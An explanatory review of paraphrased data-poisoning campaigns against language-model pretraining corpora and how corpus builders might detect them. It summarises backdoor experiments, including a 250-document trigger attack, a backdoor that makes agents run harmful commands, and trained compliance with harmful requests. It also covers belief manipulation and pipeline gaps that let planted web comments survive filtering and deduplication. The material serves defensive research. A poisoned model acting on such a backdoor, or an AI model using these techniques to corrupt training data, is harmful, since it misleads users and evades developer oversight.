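# Detecting Coordinated, Paraphrased Poisoning Campaigns in Pretraining Data

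## What a paraphrased poisoning campaign is and where it could be caught

Developers first train a large language model on a pretraining corpus, a collection of documents that are mostly crawled web pages. The model learns most of what it knows from this corpus. Nobody reads every page before training, so anyone who can publish on the web can try to influence a future model. Data poisoning means placing documents in training data to change how the trained model behaves. In a paraphrased campaign, one source publishes many documents that carry the same message in different wording.

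The people who assemble the corpus, at an AI company, a university or a non-profit, are best placed to notice a paraphrased poisoning campaign. It is unclear how well they could do this, because no published study seems to have planted such a campaign in a pretraining corpus and tested which detectors found it. The evidence comes from related cases, including fake comments to a US regulator, state propaganda and false medical claims, and each tests only part of the problem.

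### From web page to training data

Suppose a marketing firm wants chatbots two years from now to recommend the Brenlow, a kettle that does not exist. The firm has a language model write 300 differently worded pages praising it and spreads them over 80 sites: appliance blogs, a recipe collection, a few forums and a gift guide. The firm then waits for crawlers, programs that automatically fetch web pages. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public web archive. Each monthly release holds roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research lab at the US think tank the Atlantic Council.

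Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual next steps in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Software extracts the main text from each page's HTML, and another program identifies the language. Developers then use rules of thumb to remove pages that don't resemble normal prose, and some add a classifier, a small model that scores each page for quality. Near the end, deduplication removes documents that repeat others. Developers train on what remains.

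Most pages are filtered out before they reach a training corpus. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,904 raw responses from Common Crawl through reproductions of three published pipelines. The FineWeb pipeline kept 8.7%, the C4 pipeline kept 15.3% and the DCLM-baseline pipeline kept 0.2%. At those rates, about 26 of the 300 kettle pages would get through FineWeb's pipeline, 46 through C4's and perhaps one through DCLM-baseline's. Fluent English pages would probably do better, since only 28.1% of the raw sample was in English. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that poisoning studies have to estimate these losses, which earlier work mostly ignored.

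During crawling, a defender still has access to much of a page's provenance, including its domain, host, dates and often its author. After extraction, little may remain besides the text, a web address and a time stamp. Deduplication is the only step in this sequence that compares documents with one another.

### Near-duplicates and semantic duplicates

Deduplication compares wording, which can be measured by the overlap in n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. If one page about a kettle contains the sentence "The Brenlow kettle boils a litre of water in under a minute and never needs descaling", and another has the same sentence ending in "cleaning", each sentence has 14 three-word runs. They share 13 of the 15 distinct runs, an overlap of 87%. Documents that share most of their n-grams are near-duplicates, and a hashing method called MinHash can find them in a large corpus without comparing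 every pair.

Another page might say, "Four cups of hot water are ready before the toast pops up, and limescale has yet to appear in our Brenlow." This sentence makes much the same two claims as the sentence about descaling, that the kettle is fast and stays free of scale, but the two don't share even two consecutive words, so MinHash can't match them. Sentences like these, which match in content but share little wording, are semantic duplicates.

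To compare meaning, a defender can turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If one pictures each list as an arrow, it is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and |u| is the length of the arrow u. The result is 1 when both arrows point the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. With three made-up ones, the descaling sentence might be (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and the toast sentence (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), which gives 0.98. A sentence about bus timetables at (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) would score only 0.28 against the descaling sentence. But an honest owner's praise of a real kettle would also score high. A complaint that the Brenlow is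 slow and furs up within a week might too, because the subject is the same.

The harm depends on what the model learns from the pages. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker also tampers with the training procedure. Someone who only publishes web pages can do only data poisoning. Most of the attacks in the review use a trigger, such as the meaningless string "cf". A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the prompt. A backdoor version of the kettle campaign might put "seven quiet marmots" next to "Buy the Brenlow" on every page, and the model would then recommend the kettle only to users who typed the marmot phrase. Belief manipulation has no trigger and shifts what a model asserts or prefers for every user, so anyone who asks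 for a good kettle is told about the Brenlow.

The marketing firm's goal is belief manipulation, and its pages contain no odd phrase for a defender to search for. Researchers know more about backdoors, and 250 documents have been enough to plant one in models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which behaviour planted during pretraining survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A developer therefore cannot rely on that later training to remove the effects of a poisoned corpus.

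### Why a single page gives little away

Each of the 300 pages about kettles is grammatical and looks ordinary by itself, and praising a kettle is not a reason to delete a page. The evidence of a campaign is in how the pages relate to each other.

Page-by-page checks do badly even on text with outright errors. Zhang and colleagues collected output from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers deliberately faulty prose and code. Human annotators found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents they audited, but a public code-cleaning pipeline kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of raw code from GitHub. A classifier for educational value scored the faulty prose slightly above real web text, at 1.21 against 1.14. When six language models were asked to find the defects, their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance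 and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92. A kettle page would be harder still to catch, because nothing in it looks wrong unless the reader knows that the kettle doesn't exist.

Comparing every page with every other page takes a lot of computation. Two billion documents form about 2 × 10¹⁸ pairs, of which only 44,850 are pairs of kettle pages. A machine that made a billion comparisons a second would need about 63 years to compare them all. Practical methods skip nearly all of the comparisons and miss some matches as a result.

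### Similar texts, common source, intent

Suppose a search finds the 300 pages. The defender still knows only that they share a message, as many legitimate texts do. Newspapers rewrite the same agency report, students summarise the same novel, and a kettle that really does boil fast will get hundreds of reviews saying so.

Showing that the texts have a common source requires evidence from outside the text, such as sites registered on the same day, a shared hosting account, or supposedly unrelated blogs that publish in the same order. Researchers call accounts or sites coordinated when they act under common direction, which they usually infer from similarities too improbable to be accidental. If eighty sites that had never mentioned kettles all began writing about them in the same week, that would be hard to explain without coordination.

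Coordinated paraphrasing does not by itself show intent to deceive, since a manufacturer's dealers may all openly post variations on its brochure. To show deceit, a defender would have to establish either that the publisher knew the claims were false or that it hid who was behind the pages. In AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, described the ambiguity: "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign."

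A corpus builder often doesn't need proof of intent to remove documents. Dropping 299 of 300 interchangeable kettle reviews does a model very little harm, whoever wrote them. Publicly accusing a company or a government, however, requires all three kinds of evidence.

### What a model learned and what a chatbot looked up

A false claim can get into a chatbot's answer through training or retrieval. In training, text changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web while answering and draws on the pages it finds, without changing its weights. LLM grooming is the practice of publishing content in bulk so that language models absorb it during training or retrieve it when answering.

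Accounts of poisoning often confuse poisoned training data with poisoned pages that a chatbot retrieves when answering. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page of lies about which tech reporters are best at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claims in less than 24 hours. Developers do not train and release a new model in a day, so despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly retrieved the page.

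Retrieval and training also call for different remedies. As DFRLab points out, a company can block an offending domain when its model answers a question, but once the content is in the weights, DFRLab sees no fix short of retraining. A claim learned in training also lacks the source link that retrieved claims tend to have, and it may surface only when the next model comes out, long after the pages went up.

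One way to check whether a model was trained on an article is to give it the opening and see whether it can complete the rest. DFRLab did this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without chat training. The model completed an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word; Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The lab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation's news site, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that a page in the archive was not necessarily used in training. That is surely right, since Meta filters its data, but a failed completion is weak evidence that any particular page was left out, because a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it. The test is even weaker for a paraphrased campaign, because no single passage recurs often enough for the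 model to memorize it.

### States, companies and activists

States have an interest in how chatbots describe their wars and rivals. The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites with millions of articles, and DFRLab considers it almost certainly an attempt to shape what chatbots say about these subjects.

Some companies already pay for campaigns very like the kettle campaign to attract customers. For a consumer-rights show in March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV arranged for an invented wristband, the Apollo-9, to be promoted with claims that it had quantum-entanglement sensors.

 

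Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reported that two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband within hours after a little more than a dozen articles were uploaded. Companies that sell this service call it generative engine optimisation. According to CGTN (2026), software usually writes the articles, many accounts post them, and AI systems crawl them and treat their agreement as confirmation. Three months of the service cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project (2026), and one provider said it had served more than 200 clients in a year. The speed again suggests that the models retrieved the articles rather than trained on them. But the articles stay on the web, so crawlers can also collect them for the next pretraining corpus.

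Activists aim instead to make the models worse, and in 2026 several groups tried to do this openly. The Reddit community r/poisonai, which dates from January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, invents news for AI systems to pick up. One favourite story was that US Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that in June the search engine's AI answers said both Vance and President Trump had died of it. *Incident 1644* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records that the answer cited a false article on a site named WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and fixed the result. The citations and the invented date of Trump's death, less than three weeks earlier, show that this claim also came from retrieval. There is no public evidence that any model has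 learned the story in training.

Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content is "clearly satire". The members of r/poisonai declare their purpose and post in one place, so a corpus builder can remove their posts by excluding that community. This does not remove the WKNA49 article, which repeated the same story on another site.

Poison Fountain started around the turn of the year. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement from its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Website owners who take part forward crawlers' requests to the service, which generates a new faulty document each time. Of 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected in August 2026, 98% were unique. The documents share no message, so this is not a paraphrased campaign, but it poses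 the same problem for deduplication. Other activists run crawler tarpits, endless mazes of generated pages that waste a crawler's time.

Very little of this material has been found in training data so far. Zhang and colleagues checked eight sites that Reddit users had disclosed as serving such output. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them: 495 from a tarpit named Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The team found only one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two earlier crawls. FineWeb's crawls ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so they could not have captured its output. The team did not train a model on the output, and its effect on models remains unmeasured.

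Zhang and colleagues suggest that corpus builders follow such disclosures, a signal that does not depend on a page's content but can miss a lot. Of all the tool output the team found in Common Crawl, 88.5% (4,353 distinct documents) came from two other sites that no Reddit post in the study had disclosed. Both sites belong to the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit.

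## The 250-document backdoor: how small a campaign can be

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant one simple backdoor, however much other text the model was trained on. So few pages are harder to find than poison that fills a large part of the corpus. Earlier experiments usually set the poison at a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, an attacker would need more documents every time the corpus grew, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

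### Seventy-two models

The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. It also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and corpus, with corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

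Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, a short fixed string, came next, followed by a long run of random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this backdoor because its effect is visible during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions.

To measure success, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

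perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Each trained model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and the team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

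With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The team didn't test any number between 100 and 250, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. That is 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus of 260 billion tokens, or one token in about 620,000. It is 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus of 12 billion tokens. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though these shares differ by a factor of more than 20. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

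The figure of 250 counts only documents that reach training, because the team put them straight into the corpus without running them through a cleaning pipeline. If FineWeb's pipeline kept 8.7% of the poisoned documents, as it did with the raw pages described above, about 2,900 would have to be on the web for 250 to reach training.

### Density, later training and fine-tuning

Training from scratch is expensive, so the team tested other factors by resuming training on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved halfway through. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a three-word trigger.

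A model is trained on data in batches, and its weights are updated after each one. Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned documents in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often poisoned batches occurred. Overall poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on. When poisoned batches held many of these documents, the attack needed somewhat more of them in total, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. This effect would hardly matter in a real campaign, since a few hundred pages shuffled into a web-scale corpus would rarely share a batch.

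Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor. The attack's success rate started near 100% and fell slowly over at least 1,700 more batches. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but three runs were too few to show a pattern.

The team then repeated the test in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model, learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed. Across the same range of dataset sizes, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, reached 80% success at switching to German with 50 to 90 poisoned examples.

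A formula fitted to the Llama results shows how weak the dependence is:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The team warns that other formulas would fit the same data points. The formula for the Pythia pretraining runs does not include n.

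### What survives chat training

None of the 72 models went through chat training. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%. This training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor could not target it so directly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites the study by Souly and colleagues as one of two showing that planted behaviour survives later training, but the study's results do not support that.

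*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025) gives better evidence of survival. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied Poison Fountain, trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. They then trained the models for chat, first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and then with direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers.

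A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived both stages and worked on up to 100% of prompts. It was still clearly effective when the poison made up 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens. A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions, also survived. A third, meant to make the model answer harmful requests, did not work. The models had not learned it properly even before chat training, and the team suspects that learning such behaviour takes more examples.

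Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reproduced the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors in a model of about 1.5 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens. They used 235 million poisoned tokens, about 0.11% of the total, so their result confirms that the attacks work but not that 250 documents are enough.

*Agentic Backdoors*, from October 2026, describes a harder test, in which the backdoor had to make agents that type commands into a computer run a harmful one. The agents were trained from models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned and a common kind of file path as the trigger, the success rate after all the later training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string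 as the trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%.

The researchers then reduced the poison for the rare-string version to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus. The agent still executed the command on 1.4% of prompts, though this result comes from a single run. Souly's team had needed only a tenth as many documents, yet this backdoor seldom worked. The documents were shorter, at about 200 tokens each, and the agent had been through much more training, but the comparison is still a reason not to treat 250 as a general threshold. Nobody seems to have published a pretraining test on a model larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure to today's leading models is also an extrapolation.

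### Fixed number or percentage

*Hubble*, a set of models built to study memorisation, provides contrary evidence. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same book passages, invented biographies and test questions into two corpora, one of 100 billion tokens and one of 500 billion. Some texts were inserted once and others up to 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. On nearly all the tests, an 8-billion-parameter model remembered a text less well after training on the larger corpus, even though the text appeared equally often in both.

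Model size may be part of the explanation. In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, larger corpora were paired with larger models, which can learn from fewer examples, and this could offset the dilution. But their 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models also gave similar results across a fourfold range of corpus sizes. The kind of test probably matters too, because a perplexity increase of 200 is so far above the threshold of 50 that some weakening could go unnoticed, whereas the graded memory tests in *Hubble* would show it.

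The timing of the insertions also mattered. When Wei and colleagues put all of them in the first quarter of training, the final model did not retain them, but when they put them in the last quarter, it retained more than if they had been spread evenly. Developers shuffle their data, so a campaign's pages would normally be scattered through the whole run.

Facts may also need to make up a minimum percentage of the training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) examined models trained on a mixture of web text and a dataset dense with facts. Below a critical share of the mixture, a model could gain nothing from the factual data. The paper attributes this to limited capacity, because a small model lowers its overall error more by using its capacity on common web text. The critical share varies predictably with model size. However, the finding concerns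 whole datasets of facts, and a single claim about a kettle needs very little capacity.

Percentage clearly matters when the aim is to make a model worse in general, as it is for Poison Fountain. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models with and without corrupted text and measured how much the corruption raised perplexity on clean text. The damage followed a power law:

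Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and C and a are fitted numbers that change with model size and training time. The rise in perplexity approaches zero as the poisoned share does. A few hundred bad documents in a large corpus would therefore leave a model's general quality almost unchanged, even if they planted a backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that, without the trigger, the output of their poisoned models was indistinguishable in perplexity from that of clean ones. A developer therefore cannot count on ordinary quality tests to reveal a small campaign.

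### From a trigger to a belief

The kettle campaign has no trigger, so the closest experiment is the fourth attack by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, on belief manipulation. They wrote 50 comparisons between products, such as Citroen and Renault cars, and 50 between facts, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with answers for each comparison. Forty of these went into the training data as short chats in which the assistant always favoured the same side, and in the factual comparisons that side was wrong. The other ten were used for testing.

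After chat training, the poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts, on questions that were not in their training data. The team compared the probabilities the model assigned to two answers, which is a weaker test than checking whether it recommends a Citroen unprompted.

The dose was large, at 100 million tokens. If the team divided them evenly, each comparison received a million tokens, and each of the 4,000 question-and-answer pairs accounted for 25,000. The published example of a pair is a few dozen tokens long, so each pair probably appeared hundreds of times in the corpus, and deduplication could remove many of the copies. By contrast, the 26 kettle pages that might get through FineWeb's pipeline would contain about 16,000 tokens, at 600 tokens a page.

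The team did not test whether smaller doses could change beliefs, so the minimum dose is unknown. Graf and colleagues did test smaller doses, using planted comments. Comments making up 0.001% of tokens shifted the preferences of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11 percentage points, and about 2 points of that shift remained after chat training.

| Study | What the poison planted | Dose | Result |
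|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | Worked at every size, before chat training |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 1 million tokens | Worked after chat training |
| *Agentic Backdoors* | Harmful command after a rare trigger | 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens | Worked on 1.4% of prompts after all later training |
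| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Preferences in 100 comparisons | 100 million tokens | Measurable shift after chat training |

Beliefs may behave differently from triggers because poisoned documents about a meaningless string have no competition in the corpus, whereas a false claim about Mount Everest's height competes with thousands of pages that give the real one. For beliefs, the share of statements on a subject that are false may therefore matter more than their share of the whole corpus. *Layer of Truth* (2025) offers a way to study this. It continues training an existing model on true and false versions of the same statements, with the false ones making up between 10% and 100%, and tracks which version the model prefers.

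By this measure, the Brenlow is an easy case for the marketing firm, because no honest page mentions it. But even without competing pages, a model may need to train on a lot of text. Bordt and Pawelczyk added 26 million tokens about invented but realistic entities, adjusting the amount during training to keep the model learning. By the end, the model correctly answered 25% of the factual questions about these entities.

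### Paraphrases and exact repeats

Thorough paraphrases get past deduplication. If models also learn more from varied wording, paraphrasing both hides a campaign and strengthens it.

*Hubble* offers the most direct comparison of exact and paraphrased repetition. Its invented biographies include details such as each person's nationality, birthplace, university and email address. Wei and colleagues trained one set of models on exact copies of the biographies and another on versions that GPT-4.1 mini had reworded. They then gave the models only a person's name and asked for a detail. For biographies repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies.

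The likely reason is that exact copies teach a sequence of words. The model trained on them did very well when the prompt reproduced the biography up to the missing detail, and much worse when the prompt gave only the name. Varied wording forces a model to connect the name with the detail. The marketing firm needs this second kind of learning, because a user who asks for a good kettle will not quote the opening of a planted page.

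The advantage did not extend to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrased versions of its questions and answers, and the model still could not answer the original questions. Claims about a product look more like the biographies, since they attach a few simple attributes to a name, but nobody has tested them this way.

Removing exact copies also protects less than one might expect. The model trained by Bordt and Pawelczyk completed 74.4% of one set of passages word for word, although those passages never appeared verbatim in its training data.

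Safety researchers now run paraphrased campaigns on their own models to plant false beliefs, for instance to make a model believe that nobody is testing it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes news articles, textbook passages, scripts and other texts that all treat a false fact as true. The researchers then train the target model on these texts as if they were web pages.

Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined how deep such beliefs go in *Believe It or Not*. According to a summary of the results in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), only synthetic documents produced beliefs that passed three kinds of test. The model used the false fact when reasoning about related matters, maintained it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents real knowledge. Putting the fact in the prompt did not produce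 beliefs that passed these tests.

Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 such models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. The models relied on the false fact even in numerical estimates several steps removed from it. When users pushed back, these models kept to the fact more often than models that were given it only in a prompt.

These experiments show that varied documents work well, but they provide little evidence about how few are enough. All 10,000 documents concern one fact and are used after pretraining, so trillions of unrelated tokens do not dilute them. Sutradhar and Roger also did not train a model on 10,000 copies of a single document for comparison.

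Two pretraining studies narrow the gap a little. *Data Mixing* reports that adding compact rephrasings of facts helped models learn them when factual data was a small part of the mixture. *Agentic Backdoors* compared poisoned sample chats, in which the assistant ran the harmful command, with poisoned prose that stated the rule as a manual or forum answer might. Both kinds of document varied in topic and style. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7% of the time with prose and 3.2% with chats. A campaign of normal-looking web pages is therefore not at a disadvantage, at least for backdoors.

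The evidence suggests that paraphrasing strengthens a campaign about simple facts, but that evidence comes mainly from one set of biographies. The size of the benefit for a campaign of a few hundred web pages is unknown.

### What a defender could look for

The documents in the 250-document experiment would be fairly easy to spot because they all contain the same trigger followed by random tokens. A corpus builder could list strings that occur in a few hundred documents and almost nowhere else, then check what comes after them. The list would be long, since the web is full of rare strings such as serial numbers and usernames, but few of them come before a page of gibberish. Zhang, Rando and colleagues did not run a filter for high perplexity, but they think one might also catch this kind of poison, while their belief-manipulation texts would probably pass most filters.

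*Agentic Backdoors* argues that poison in ordinary prose leaves little for filters to find. That is true of filters that check one page at a time, but a search for strings repeated across documents might find the paper's poisoned documents, because they all had to contain the same command with the same web address.

The kettle pages share only the name Brenlow. Every new product's name suddenly appears on hundreds of pages, so the name does not distinguish the campaign from an ordinary launch. Pages that praise a government or cast doubt on a vaccine share only the common words for their subject, so a detector can connect them only by their meaning or origin.

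Signs of machine writing may also help identify a campaign. Slocum and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to rate how artificial 40 of their synthetic documents looked. On most subjects it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that carried an explicit warning. After training on documents about one subject, the model rated documents on that subject as more realistic. A defender should therefore use a model that has not been trained on the suspect pages. Honest publishers also write with language models, so a high rating is more useful for examining a group of pages that already looks suspicious than for searching a whole corpus.

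## Comments planted on web pages: what survives the cleaning of a corpus

Graf and colleagues (July 2026) began at an earlier point than the experiments above, with a comment that a stranger posts under an article. They estimated how often such a comment would still be in the text when training starts, then measured what models learn from such comments.

A defender has less provenance information for a comment than for a page. A corpus builder who finds the kettle firm's own blogs can drop them. But if the firm praises the Brenlow in a comment under a real recipe, the page belongs to an honest publisher, and its domain, host and author give no information about the firm. Earlier studies of web poisoning looked at narrower routes, such as editing Wikipedia or buying expired domains that published datasets still listed.

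### The HalfLife estimate

The team calls its method HalfLife. It multiplies the chances of getting through three stages:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(extracted) × P(kept)

The first term is the chance that a page accepts comments from outsiders, which was 3.4% in a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. The second, 71.9%, is the chance that a comment remains after software converts the page's HTML to plain text. The third, 5.5%, is the chance that the extracted text then passes the filters of Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the open language model Olmo 3.

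0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed. Since 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013) to get that many comments into training.

An attempt here means picking a page at random, and most pages don't accept comments. Of 190,000 pages, about 6,500 would accept one, so the number of comments posted would be in the thousands, which is a small amount of spam by the standards of the web.

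At about 50 tokens each, 250 comments would also total only 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the tokens in that experiment's 250 documents.

A second count by the team supports the 3.4% figure. In 100 files from the December 2025 release of Common Crawl, 372,883 pages had comment software, and 84,429 of them let people post without an account. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports that the whole release holds 2.16 billion pages in 100,000 files. If the 100 files were of average size, they held about 2.2 million pages, of which 17% had comment software and 3.9% let people post without an account.

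The other two terms are less certain. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, because that could have harmed users or systems. They ran copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, on their own machines and confirmed that a posted comment came through extraction intact. But those copies had no moderator, and their default settings allowed anonymous comments. The team also looked for comment sections in the pages' HTML, which doesn't show spam protection on the server, so they acknowledge that 3.4% may be too high. They also acknowledge that the private crawlers and filters of large AI companies may differ from Common Crawl and Dolma 3.

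The choice of extraction software could greatly affect whether a planted comment survives. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) applied one set of filters to text from three common extractors. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one extractor. The differences were partly systematic, since on 26.7% of the larger domains a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of the surviving pages. The paper recommends pooling the output of all three, which yielded up to 71% more text. However, pooling also lets a planted comment into the corpus if it survives with any one of the extractors.

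### What the Dolma 3 filters look for

The *Olmo 3* technical report (2025) describes each filter and how much it removed. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. In the table, the first seven percentages are shares of that original pool, and the others are shares of what was left when each step began.

| Step | What it targets | Removed |
|---|---|---|
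| Web address | Banned words in the address, mostly for spam and adult sites | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Documents with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Internal repetition | Documents that repeat themselves | 12.5% |
| Line clean-up | Lines full of numbers or stock phrases such as "items in cart" | 2.8% |
| Language | Documents that a classifier does not recognise as English | 2.4% |
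| Sentences | Documents with under five sentences, or with many malformed ones | 3.7% |
| Exact deduplication | Identical documents | 67% |
| MinHash deduplication | Near-duplicates | 23% |
| Substring deduplication | Repeated passages of at least 500 bytes | 14% of the text |
| Quality | The lowest-scoring 40% of documents on each topic | 40% |

Apart from the line clean-up and substring deduplication, these steps accept or reject whole documents. A 50-word comment hardly changes a page's length, language or proportion of symbols, so whether it is kept depends on the article above it. The repetition filter only checks for repeats within a page, so it misses a sentence that occurs once on each of ten thousand pages. The 5.5% therefore probably measures how the steps treat ordinary pages with comments, and is little evidence of whether the filters recognise poison.

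Another of the team's experiments supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 repeatedly revised comments that contained false claims, slurs on public figures or false statements about a model's identity, and after each round it received feedback on which ones had passed the pipeline. The survival rate did not rise significantly. This is only partly good news for defenders, because fluent falsehoods were passing from the start. One simulated page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 0.003 for quality, well above the threshold of 0.00001 for its topic. The classifier that gives these scores was trained to distinguish explanations and chat answers from ordinary web text, and it cannot check facts.

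Document-level deduplication did not change how many comments survived, because even word-for-word copies of a comment create too little overlap between pages. Suppose two unrelated articles of 1,000 words each carry the same 47-word comment. Each page then has 1,045 three-word runs, and the two pages share 45 of them. Their overlap is 45 out of 2,045 distinct runs, or 2.2%, while Dolma 3's MinHash step looks for pairs with an overlap of 80%.

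Substring deduplication compares passages inside documents, but it only detects repeated passages of at least 500 bytes. One of the team's comments, which recommends Citroen over Renault for rural driving, is about 300 bytes long. Repeated comments of that length would normally be too short for this step to detect.

Deduplication can even remove the clean version of a page and keep the one with the planted comment. When Dolma 3's MinHash step finds near-duplicates, it keeps the one with the latest crawl date. If someone adds a 47-word comment to a 1,000-word article, the snapshots from before and after overlap by more than 95%, so the step would discard the older, clean one. The developers split the corpus into 32 parts and compared documents only within each part, so both snapshots would often stay. Either way, the comment remains unless a moderator deletes it before a later crawl.

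The last stage of the pipeline can then duplicate a comment that survives cleaning. Olmo 3's developers repeated their best-rated web text up to seven times in the training data, and any comment left in that text would be repeated with it.

### Why advertisements failed as a route

Advertisements can also put text on thousands of other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined ads that advertising networks place automatically, without the site owner choosing them, and found that the ads' text does not reach a corpus.

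Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, so advertising slots are still empty. The team found more than a million advertising units on 330,567 archived pages. Of these units, 92.9% were empty placeholders, 6.9% were impossible to classify and 0.15% were image banners. None contained a text advertisement.

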